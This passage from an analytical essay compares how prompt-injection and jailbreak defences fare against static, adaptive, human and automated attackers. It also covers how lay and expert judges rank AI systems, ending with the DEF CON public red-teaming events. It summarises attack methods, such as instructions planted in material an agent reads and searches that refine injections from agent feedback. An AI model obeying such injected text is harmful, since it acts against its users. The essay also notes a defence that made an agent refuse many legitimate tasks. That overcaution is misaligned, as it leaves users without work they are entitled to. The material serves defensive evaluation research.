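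MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a set of static attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that change the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. PIGuard, a filter that checks incoming text for injected instructions, did somewhat better, at 71%. A low rate against static attacks was therefore almost no help in predicting how often an adaptive attack would succeed.

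The 12 defences can't be ranked by these headline figures, because the researchers mostly kept the benchmark from each defence's original paper and chose whichever attack they expected to work best against it. They say they did not aim to compare defences, and they warn that the results aren't necessarily comparable.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affected how often attacks succeeded. MELON is a defence that runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it still takes the same actions. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, an automated attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of how it works. Professionals who read the research on a defence before attacking it might gain a similar advantage over students who don't.

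### People and an automated search

The same project included a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing simulated office tasks. In 29 scenarios, each a combination of a model, a defence and a task, the researchers could compare the entrants with an automated search attack. A language model proposed injected texts and revised them based on how the agent responded, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

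| Attacker | Scenarios broken, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| All entrants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| Two other individuals who tried every scenario | Below 69% |

In the 100% figure, a scenario counts as broken if any entrant broke it. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, so the number of people may explain much of the result. The search attack ran only once on each scenario, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have improved its results considerably.

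The comparison with individuals is more relevant to a buyer, but only three people tried every scenario, and entrants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The best of the three beat the automated search by about two scenarios out of 29, so the search did about as well as a good competitor and is a plausible stand-in for a fairly skilled person. These figures combine all the defences into one total, so they don't show whether the same defences were hard for people and for the search.

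### When the defended system looks weaker

The competition also tested five of the defences by pairing each defended system with an undefended one that used the same model and task. Entrants didn't know whether a defence was present. In 17 of the 30 pairs, the defended system had the higher ASR, measured as the share of submitted attacks that succeeded. For example, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 23.8% with a filter called PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The exception was MELON, which lowered the rate in five of its six pairs.

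PromptGuard is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, because it is a filter and can only block text from reaching the model. If entrants had sent the same attacks to both systems, the defended one should have had an equal or lower ASR, apart from chance. The increase must therefore come mainly from differences in who attacked each system, how often they did so and which attacks they used.

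An invented example shows how this can happen. Here the defence works against both skilled attackers and beginners, but skilled attackers make most of the attempts on the defended system:

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 20 of 200 succeed (10%) | 64 of 800 succeed (8%) |
| Beginners | 16 of 800 succeed (2%) | 2 of 200 succeed (1%) |
| Everyone | 36 of 1,000 succeed (3.6%) | 66 of 1,000 succeed (6.6%) |

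The scoring rules could have had a similar effect. Entrants earned more points for shorter attacks, and whoever found the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep submitting after their first success. Suppose someone succeeds on the 20th attempt, then submits 30 shortened versions, half of which work. Their success rate is 32%, compared with 5% if they had stopped at the first success. A system that received more of these shortened attacks would look weaker, even if it had been just as hard to break the first time.

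These results also don't give a reliable ranking of the five defences, because the competition tested each one on a different task and the tasks may not have been equally difficult. The numbers of successful attacks, such as 265 against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON, don't give one either, because they aren't adjusted for how much effort entrants made.

### Comparing the two rankings

One set of results in *The Attacker Moves Second* does allow a rough test of ranking transfer. The researchers ran the same static attack and the same kind of search attack against four models, each with no defence and with seven different defences. Attack success rates for two of the models were:

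| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | MetaSecAlign, static | MetaSecAlign, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 4% | 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 6% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 4% | 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 4% | 82% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 84% |

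The paper doesn't report a rank correlation, but Kendall's tau is easy to calculate from these figures. Eight conditions make 28 pairs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two attacks put 22 pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders. Another two pairs tie on the static attack and one ties on the search attack. The version of tau that adjusts for ties is therefore

(22 − 3) / √((28 − 2) × (28 − 1)) = 0.72

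which is fairly strong agreement. On MetaSecAlign, the attacks agree on 14 pairs and disagree on nine. Four pairs tie on the static attack and one on the search attack, so tau is 5/√(24 × 27), or only 0.20. For the ordinary version of Llama 3.3, which isn't in the table, tau is 0.26. On the fourth model, GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded under any condition, so tau is undefined, although the search attack's success rates ranged from 47% to 81%.

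Chance could explain much of the low figure for MetaSecAlign. The search attack ran on 80 test cases. If the static attack ran on the same 80, its rates of 0% to 6% represent zero to about five successes, and one extra success could move a defence several places. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack's rates are bunched at the high end instead, with six of the eight between 90% and 100%.

Some of the agreement on Gemini comes from including the undefended model, which both attacks broke most often. Without that model, tau falls from 0.72 to 0.62 on Gemini and from 0.26 to 0.10 on Llama 3.3, but barely changes on MetaSecAlign.

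The static attack was a better guide for a buyer who wanted only the strongest defence. PIGuard had the lowest static ASR on Llama 3.3 and tied with MELON for the lowest on Gemini and MetaSecAlign. It also had the lowest search ASR on all three models. A buyer who chose MELON where the two tied would have had a search ASR 18 percentage points higher on Gemini and 20 points higher on MetaSecAlign.

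But while PIGuard kept ASR low, it also reduced the share of users' ordinary tasks that the Gemini-based agent completed, from 74% without a defence to 39%. An agent that refuses many legitimate requests would also be hard to trick, so a ranking by ASR alone can favour a defence that nobody would want to use, whoever the attackers are.

The attacker's knowledge could also have changed the order. With Llama 3.3, MELON's 76% against an attacker who knew nothing about it would make it the second strongest of the eight conditions, behind PIGuard. Its 95% against an attacker who knew how it worked puts it fourth, behind Model Armor and Protect AI as well. This comparison is rough, because attackers may not have had equivalent knowledge of the other defences, but it suggests that defences that rely on secrecy may rank too high when the attackers are students who haven't studied them.

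If most defences eventually fail, the number of attempts they withstand may separate them better than ASR. On Gemini, the search took a median of 13 queries to find its first successful attack with no defence, and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude cases the search never broke, so they understate how many queries it takes to break the stronger defences.

### Attackers with different capabilities

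Static and adaptive attacks differ in kind as well as in strength. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured attacker strength more gradually, by having language models of varying capability try to jailbreak one another. They tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target, using four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. They first removed the attacking models' tendency to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't make a capable attacker look weak.

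The main measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success across the targets rose almost in a straight line with its score on this test. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues then modelled success as

logit(ASR) = k × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) + b

where the expression in brackets is the capability gap, k is the slope and b sets the target's general level of resistance. ASR here is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, using the best of the methods. With the median values across targets, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, an attacker whose score equals the target's succeeds on about 31% of requests. The figure is about 72% when the gap is one unit in the attacker's favour and 7% when it is one unit in the target's favour.

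This is close to the skill model, with a test score in place of an attacker's skill. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line to each target, so the slopes can differ and the targets' ranking can change with the score. However, their main analysis concerns the level of attack success and doesn't test whether the ranking holds.

Panfilov and colleagues found that four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores would predict, even when the attacker was far more capable. They suspect that unusually heavy safety training is the reason. A weak attacker might fail against both an early Llama model and a more capable recent one, and the equal scores could hide important differences between them.

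The ranking of the attack methods changed with the target. With the same number of queries, PAIR and TAP did better overall than Crescendo and PAP, but Crescendo and PAP did better on the more robust targets. Students who compared the four methods on a model that is easy to attack could therefore recommend the wrong ones to professionals testing a more robust one.

Good judgement helped attackers mainly when they had to choose a single attempt. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacking model the same and varied the model that scored its attempts. More capable scorers produced higher success rates when only the top-rated attempt counted, but the scorer made almost no difference when a success on any of 25 attempts counted. Experts might likewise have a larger advantage over students in a contest that allows one submission than in one that accepts every attempt.

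Panfilov and colleagues also predict from their results that human red-teaming will become less effective as models improve. They represent a human red-teamer as an attacker scoring 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. This is a weak basis for the prediction, because academic knowledge is not the same as skill in attacking. In their study, attackers' success was more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion matters, which would favour some people with no technical training.

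Automated attackers may also miss weaknesses that people find. Panfilov and colleagues note that some human strategies don't emerge naturally from automated methods but work on many models once someone has discovered them. Their examples include the multi-message attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li and colleagues, 2024). If a defence's main weakness appears only in long conversations, a ranking based on attacks by a capable program that sends only single messages could place it too high. However, Panfilov and colleagues also cite research in which the most capable language models performed about as well as experienced human red-teamers.

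### Seven models against stronger and stronger attackers

The clearest evidence that a ranking can hold when attacker strength changes comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested seven models against prompt injections from four attackers of increasing capability. Each attacker was a group of 16 copies of a Gemini model that worked in teams and shared notes. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the target take a specific action unrelated to its user's request, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session.

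Kurakin and colleagues report resistance, the share of scenarios in which none of the first 150 attempts succeeded. A higher number therefore means a stronger model:

| Target | Resistance to the weakest attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | Resistance to the strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% |
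| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% |

Average resistance fell from 42% against the weakest attacker to 23% against the strongest, but the order of the models hardly changed. Of the 21 pairs of models, 18 kept the same order, two reversed and one tied, which gives a tau of 0.78, again calculated from the published figures. Both reversals are small enough to be chance. In one of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash led Gemini 3.8 Flash by three scenarios against the weakest attacker and trailed it by three against the strongest.

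This is an easier test than choosing between similar defences. The models fall into widely separated groups, and almost any competent attacker would rank Gemini 4 Argon first and the three models from other developers near the bottom. All the attackers also used the same method and came from the same family as four of the targets, so they may have missed the same weaknesses. Kurakin and colleagues partly addressed this by having Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash attack two of the Gemini models. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three far better than Gemini 3.6 Flash did, which matches the results from the Gemini attackers.

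A buyer who relied on the weaker attackers would have chosen the right model but greatly overestimated its safety. None of the three weaker attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. The strongest attacker broke it in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether advice could make up for a lack of capability. Some attackers on Gemini 3.8 Flash started with descriptions of strategies that had worked before, and others started with none. The advice lowered the target's resistance to the weaker attacker, another copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 91% to 73%. Resistance to the stronger attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, barely changed, from 35% to 34%. Training might similarly bring students closer to experts, though the gap between the two attackers remained large even with advice.

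Experience helped the strongest attacker more than advice did. When Gemini 4 Argon started with no strategies but could record successful ones and reuse them in later scenarios, the target's resistance fell to 5%. Professionals who spend weeks on one system can build up knowledge in the same way, but students in an hour-long exercise have little time to do so.

Old attacks are becoming less useful for ranking new models. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from Gray Swan's Arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, which they take as a sign that human red-teaming may be close to its limit. But reused attacks are static, even if talented people wrote them, so the result doesn't show that the same people would fail if they could adapt to the new models. Scores this low, like the static results on GPT-5 Mini, also leave little difference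 to rank by.

### A simulated network

Automated network defence offers another comparison, although the defenders aren't language models. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulation in which a program protects a company's computers from a scripted intruder. Programs lose points for damage and disruption, so a score closer to zero is better. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested the benchmark's two main reference programs, H-MARL and KEEP, against the standard intruder and a harsher one that takes over machines faster and concentrates on damage.

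| Program | Score against the standard intruder | Score against the harsher intruder |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL | −136 | −843 |
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |

Both programs lost about six times as many points to the harsher intruder as to the standard one, but H-MARL stayed ahead. Its leads of 51 and 273 points are large compared with the random variation that Rice and colleagues measured. The standard error of KEEP's average score over 100 runs was about 6 points with the standard intruder and 32 with the harsher one. The same variation would make it hard to separate the top two entries on the challenge's public leaderboard, whose scores differ by less than five points.

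H-MARL's lead had different causes in the two tests. The simulation deducts one point each time a program orders a machine restored from a clean copy, and KEEP does this more often. This penalty accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between the programs with the standard intruder, but only about 33 of the 273 with the harsher one, where most of the gap comes from damage and disruption. A ranking can hold from a weak attacker to a strong one partly by luck, if the two tests measure different things that happen to favour the same program.

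Another experiment by Rice and colleagues did produce a reversal. They added a rule to H-MARL that ordered a restoration whenever it detected the intruder on a machine, with a minimum interval between orders. The first version sent orders even when the program was busy, and the simulation discarded those orders but still deducted points for them. With the standard intruder, the rule prevented about 22 points of losses but added 46 points of penalties, so H-MARL did 24 points worse with the rule. With the harsher intruder, there was much more damage to prevent, and H-MARL did 98 points better with the rule.

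Someone who tested only against the standard intruder would have rejected a rule that helped against the more dangerous one. A second version of the rule, which sent orders only when the program was free, avoided the reversal. It made no clear difference against the standard intruder and gained 415 points against the more dangerous one.

The bakery could face the same problem if it paid an employee to check every unusual discount. If only students attacked the chatbot, the employee's wages might exceed the value of the cakes saved, and the owner would rank the chatbot higher without the check. If the attackers were professionals who could empty the shop, the owner would rank it higher with the check, even if the check caught the same share of attempts.

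## Do lay judges and expert judges rank AI systems alike?

Someone has to decide which attacks on an AI system succeeded. Judges are easier to compare than attackers, because researchers can show experts and lay people the same outputs. If the two groups then disagree, it can't be because one faced harder targets or thought of better attacks. Some of the most thorough comparisons come from machine translation, where judges score the output of competing programs and the organisers rank the programs by those scores.

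### Professional translators and crowdworkers

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main contest. In 2020 its judges scored short translated passages from 0 to 100. Crowdworkers judged the translations from Chinese into English by comparing them with a human translation, so they didn't need to read Chinese. Researchers and translators judged the translations from English into German against the original text.

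In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators judge ten sets of translations again for each language pair. Most came from leading programs, but human translators had written three of the German sets and two of the English ones. Using a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the professionals highlighted each error, assigned it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rated its severity. A major error, such as a wrong word that changed the meaning, usually added 5 points to the passage's score, and a minor one, such as a clumsy phrase, usually added 1. A passage too garbled to analyse scored 25. Three professionals marked each passage, and each system's final score was its average, with lower scores better.

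The new rankings were very different from WMT's. One of the human translations into German, a deliberately free rewording of an earlier translation, rose from last place to third. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert judges prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. DiDi_NLP fell from second of nine to ninth of ten among the programs translating from Chinese. Freitag and colleagues describe the correlation between the old and new scores as low for English–German and negative for Chinese–English.

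Both the judges and the scoring method had changed, so either could have caused the difference. To separate them, Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and a second group of professionals score the same translations on one scale from 0 to 6. Kendall's tau, calculated here from the published ranks, was:

| Rankings compared | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original judges; professionals marking errors | 0.29 | 0.00 |
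| Crowdworkers and professionals, both using the 0–6 scale | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Professionals using the 0–6 scale; professionals marking errors | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The professionals' rankings hardly depended on the method. For English–German, the crowdworkers' ranking was close to theirs, but the crowdworkers' scores were a poor guide to how good the translations were. The crowdworkers were more generous and saw smaller differences. Their average scores for the ten sets ran only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16.

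WMT's judges for English–German were researchers and translators, so the low figure of 0.29 isn't evidence against lay judges. The crowdworkers on the 0–6 scale agreed much better with the professionals who marked errors (0.82). WMT had collected fewer than one usable rating for every two passages, and its judges rated different documents for different systems. Sparse and uneven data may have hurt that ranking more than a lack of expertise.

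For Chinese–English, the crowdworkers did much worse. They ranked one of the human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked it second. But the programs were also harder to tell apart, with the professionals' average scores for all eight between 3.89 and 4.03. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking would take about 950 professional ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, so chance probably explains part of the disagreement.

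A buyer who relied on the crowdworkers' ranking would also have ended up with a better program than you would expect from a tau of 0.22. For Chinese, the crowdworkers ranked THUNLP first. Professionals gave it an average of 5.34 error points per passage, compared with 5.03 for the best program and 5.85 for the worst. For German, the crowdworkers and the professionals ranked the same program first.

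Crowdworkers have undervalued human translations since then too. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), crowdworkers judged German–English translations from WMT's 2022 contest. A human translation came last, whether people read the translations or listened to them. The crowdworkers compared each translation with another human translation, so a good version could lose marks for being worded differently. Professionals might have made the same mistake using this method. Reliability was also a problem, as only 42 of the 225 people who did the reading task passed the checks for it.

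Haq and colleagues say that findings like these led WMT to favour professional translators over crowdworkers. Professional annotators judged the 2025 contest, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025). For most language pairs they used Error Span Annotation, a simpler method in which judges mark errors as major or minor without naming the type, then give a score from 0 to 100.

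A newer version of this method shows judges several translations of the same text at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested it with professional translators in *Contrastive ESA*. Showing three translations together cut the time per passage from about 78 seconds to 54, and the translators' scores differed less from one another. WMT (2026) treats human assessments made with this version as the "gold standard" for a related competition. The 2026 evaluation included 383 annotators, 48 systems and 561,481 marked errors (*In the Blind*, 2026).

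### Expertise, time and criteria

Hiring professionals doesn't guarantee careful judging. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026) compared three groups who judged the same English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest. The first group was WMT's own annotators, who were professionals. The second worked in-house for the technology company Yandex and had strong English but didn't need a degree or experience in translation. The third was 13 professional linguists whom the researchers selected through tests and interviews.

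| | WMT's annotators | In-house evaluators | Selected linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage and system | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Statistically distinct groups among eight systems | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| First place | Dubformer | Dubformer | Human translation |

The in-house evaluators used nearly the same method as WMT's annotators but found about five times as many errors, so the time people spent predicted how many errors they found better than a professional title did. The linguists used a more detailed method, so their results are harder to compare with the others.

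Despite these differences, the rankings by overall score were similar. Tau was 0.79 between the linguists and each of the other groups, and all three groups ranked the same three systems last, in the same order. They disagreed only about the order of the top five, and the linguists' first and second places were 0.07 points apart on a 100-point scale. But WMT's annotators couldn't reliably separate seven of the eight systems, so some of their agreement with the linguists may have been chance.

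Rankings differed more between criteria than between groups of judges. The linguists also gave separate scores for accuracy (faithfulness to the original) and fluency (how natural the translation sounds). The human translation came third for accuracy and first for fluency. Claude 3.5 came second for accuracy and fifth for fluency. Tau between the linguists' accuracy and fluency rankings was 0.43, compared with 0.79 between different groups' overall rankings. Two groups equally skilled at noticing errors could therefore rank systems differently because one gave more weight to fluency.

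Most of the researchers worked for Yandex, which had a system in the comparison. The linguists ranked that system fifth and the in-house evaluators ranked it fourth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

A related study, by Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, measured how often judges agreed with an expert about which of two translations was better. The judges considered 300 pairs from the 2024 and 2025 contests:

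- another expert agreed 75.3% of the time;
- bilingual people without formal training in translation agreed 68.0% of the time when they saw the translations side by side, and 65.0% when they scored them separately;
- WMT's annotators agreed 42.7% of the time.

The figure for another expert is a rough upper limit, and the untrained bilinguals came within about seven points of it. They followed the same detailed method as the experts, which probably helped. WMT's annotators used the simpler method and marked only 12% of the errors that experts marked, so they may have given many pairs equal scores. Careful lay judges with good instructions seem to be a better substitute for careful experts than hurried professionals are.

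### Agreement on single answers

Studies of judges often report agreement on single answers, which isn't the same as agreement on rankings. Simple percentages of agreement can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose two judges each label 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers as failures, and five of these are the same answers. The judges agree on 90 of the 100. But two people who each picked 10 answers at random would agree on an average of 82, because most answers would be in neither selection.

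Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Weighted kappa, used for rating scales, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the common quadratic form, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

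*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three communication experts with a group of crowdworkers. Both groups read 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They then answered 21 questions about the replies, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was higher among the experts than among the crowdworkers.

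Even so, agreement between experts varied widely, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.84 and a median of 0.58. Experts agreed well about things they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), but much less about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). When two experts agree at only 0.29, we can infer little about a crowdworker's ability from a similar kappa between the crowdworker and an expert.

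Across the 21 questions, the kappas for agreement among experts correlated only weakly (0.17) with those for agreement between crowdworkers and experts. Vague questions that puzzled everybody therefore don't fully explain crowdworkers' difficulties. A project that kept only the questions on which experts agree would still have to check that crowdworkers could answer them.

Kumar and colleagues didn't rank systems, and judges who often disagree on single answers can still rank systems in nearly the same order. In the translation experiment, Freitag and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5 between the two groups of professionals on individual passages, but the groups ranked the systems almost identically. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of passages, but systematic errors remain, so a crowd that consistently prefers literal translations will get the order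 wrong however many people vote.

Sometimes there is no correct ranking. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, studied answers based on documents that a search engine had retrieved, half written by people and half by a language model. Five crowdworkers compared each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven qualities, including clarity and thoroughness. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, averaged 0.19. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers removed the workers whom a statistical model rated least competent. The statistical model estimates competence largely from how well workers' judgments match each other, so removing those workers was bound to raise agreement somewhat, whether or not the remaining workers were right.

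On about a fifth of the pairs, the crowdworkers reached no majority on most qualities. Three of the researchers acted as experts and judged 30 of these pairs. Their agreement averaged 0.03, hardly better than chance, and they chose the neutral option more often than the crowdworkers did. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that the two answers in such pairs were too similar to separate. The experts saw only pairs that had divided the crowdworkers, so the test can't show how the groups would compare on ordinary pairs. But it suggests that replacing crowdworkers with experts won't settle how to rank systems that are about equally good.

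These findings are also relevant to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers and the votes determine the ranking. Large gaps on such a leaderboard probably reflect real differences in what its voters prefer. But if voters tend to reward a fluent style while experts care more about accuracy, collecting more votes won't bring the ranking closer to the experts'.

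### What counts as a successful attack?

Judges in red-teaming must decide what counts as harm and whether an answer contains it. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to a program. Only 13 of the 76 used human judges.

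To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators from these papers on identical outputs. They sent 520 harmful requests to two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two attacks, which gave 2,080 responses. One evaluator searched for refusal phrases. Three were classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. The other four used a language model as the judge, each with its own instructions. The first author also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks by hand.

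On those 1,040 responses, the person's labels gave attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference well within chance. Six of the eight evaluators also put the models within one percentage point of each other. The remaining two disagreed about which was weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
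| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Someone could conclude that Llama 3 was safer using the HarmBench classifier, but less safe using OpenAI Moderation. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant, so the evidence for a real reversal is weaker than it appears in the table.

The causes of the two gaps are clear, however. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the annotator counted as successes, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator didn't count. Most were refusals, which it appears to have flagged because they mentioned bombs or weapons. This is a real example of a judge making different errors on different systems, a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues illustrated with invented figures.

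OpenAI Moderation's comparison of the two models was badly wrong, but its overall agreement with the annotator did little to reveal this. It gave the same label as the annotator for 92% of the responses, because nearly all of them were harmless, though kappa was only 0.21. The success rate it gave for the two models combined was 5.6%, close to the annotator's 4.6%.

The second attack, which altered the models themselves, was far more successful than the first according to all eight evaluators. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the evaluator and the model. The measured success rate also depended on the scoring rule. Using one evaluator's ratings from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a rate of 4.6% when they counted every rating of 3 or more as a success, and 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5.

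The evaluators were programs, so these results are evidence about criteria more than about lay people. They do suggest that if lay and expert judges had only the word "harmful" to guide them, lay judges might count every answer that isn't a refusal, while experts might count only answers that could do damage. The rankings might then differ even if each group applied its own rule perfectly. Giving both groups the same written criterion, with examples, would rule out that explanation for any disagreement.

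Wan and colleagues' data also suggest that an expert's time would be most useful on the responses that evaluators disagree about. All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator marked as successes. A team with one expert could ask that person to read the disputed responses and a random sample of the rest, in case the other judges had all made the same mistake.

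### Are experts a gold standard?

All these comparisons use experts as the standard for judging everyone else, which is easier to defend for some questions than for others. Wan and colleagues argue that judging harm depends on context and requires choices about values, and they describe their own annotator's labels as one reference point rather than the truth. The difficulty is milder in translation, but Popov, Negodin and colleagues concede that nobody can objectively measure the quality of an expert's judgements, so they rely on indirect signs such as how the experts were selected and how long they took.

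In some cases a lay person is the better authority. Several questions in the study by Kumar and colleagues asked how a reply would make its recipient feel. A communication expert can make an informed guess, but the recipient could answer directly. Likewise, a security professional has no special authority to decide whether a joke about somebody's religion is offensive. If experts and lay people disagree about such a joke, calling the lay judges inaccurate assumes without argument that the experts are right. People from different demographic groups may also disagree about it.

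Other questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's values, such as whether a computer program runs or whether a translation leaves out a sentence. Lay judges may be unable to answer them. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator with programming experience could judge whether code would work but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Experts can get facts wrong too, but someone can often check their judgments by running the code or looking up the claim.

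A judge who doesn't know the facts can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose people try to talk two versions of the bakery's chatbot into revealing discount codes, with 100 attempts on each. The first version gives out 30 codes but makes up 28 of them. The second gives out 10, of which 8 are real. A judge who reads only the conversations would record success rates of 30% and 10% and recommend the second version. The owner, who can try the codes at the till, would record 2% and 8% and recommend the first. The same reversal could occur with a model that readily gives worthless technical instructions and another that usually refuses but is accurate when it doesn't.

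Whether judges need this kind of knowledge depends on the criterion. For requests about weapons and hacking, Wan and colleagues counted a response as a success if it gave the steps requested, even if the steps wouldn't work. A careful lay judge can apply much of that rule. A team that wants to know whether the instructions would really help an attacker needs a specialist, who can say that they are correct except for one missing step, or that a library book contains the same information. The developer or regulator who sets the policy must then make a value judgment about whether the response is harmful enough to count as a failure.

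Agreement among experts can help show whether a question is factual, since people who know a subject should usually agree about its facts. But experts can agree and still be wrong, because people with the same training may share a blind spot. Ten security professionals could all label a response harmless because none recognised a coded insult that most teenagers would have noticed.

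## What do lay evaluators find that experts miss?

An evaluation should predict experts' results when the question is what a capable attacker could do. But the bakery's owner may worry about bad answers to ordinary questions. For example, a customer with a nut allergy might ask the chatbot which cakes are safe, and it might recommend one made with ground almonds. This failure involves no attack, and a professional who spent a week trying to extract discount codes might never see it. If the owner wants to know which of two chatbots will give customers fewer bad answers, the evaluation should predict customers' results. Professionals' results are then a substitute, and the owner needs evidence that they match what customers experience.

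Supporters of public testing often also claim that lay people find failures that experts miss. This claim is about coverage, the range of failures a group finds. Two groups can agree on a ranking even if they find different failures.

### Same order, different failures

In this invented example, customers and professionals test two chatbots, M and N. The organisers count distinct failures, so ten versions of the same failure count once.

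| Found by | Chatbot M | Chatbot N |
|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 18 | 36 |
| Professionals only | 9 | 27 |
| Both groups | 2 | 4 |

Customers found 20 failures in system M and 40 in system N, while professionals found 11 and 31. Both groups would recommend M, so a buyer choosing between the systems could rely on either group. But the two groups had only two of M's 29 known failures in common. A developer who relied only on the professionals would fix 11 failures and release M with the 18 that only customers found.

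Two groups can share few failures even if they find the same kinds. If M had 1,000 failures, all equally easy to find, two groups that each found 20 at random would share an average of only 0.4, even if everyone in both groups was a customer. The organisers could check whether chance explains a small overlap by splitting the customers in half. If the halves share eight failures with each other, but each shares only one with an equally long list from professionals, the professionals are probably looking in different places.

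Comparing coverage, like comparing rankings, also requires giving both groups the same task and time.

### The public exercises at DEF CON

The best-known public exercises took place at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a US government account, describes the 2023 event as the first public red-teaming of leading companies' language models. More than 2,200 people took part over two and a half days, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. They included 220 community college students and people from organisations usually left out of the early stages of technological change.

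OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes how participants tried to get past the safeguards of eight models, looking for problems with information integrity, privacy and harm to society. Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Anyone who tried them all would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. Feffer and colleagues based their finding that hurried crowd teams favour easy targets partly on the DEF CON exercise.

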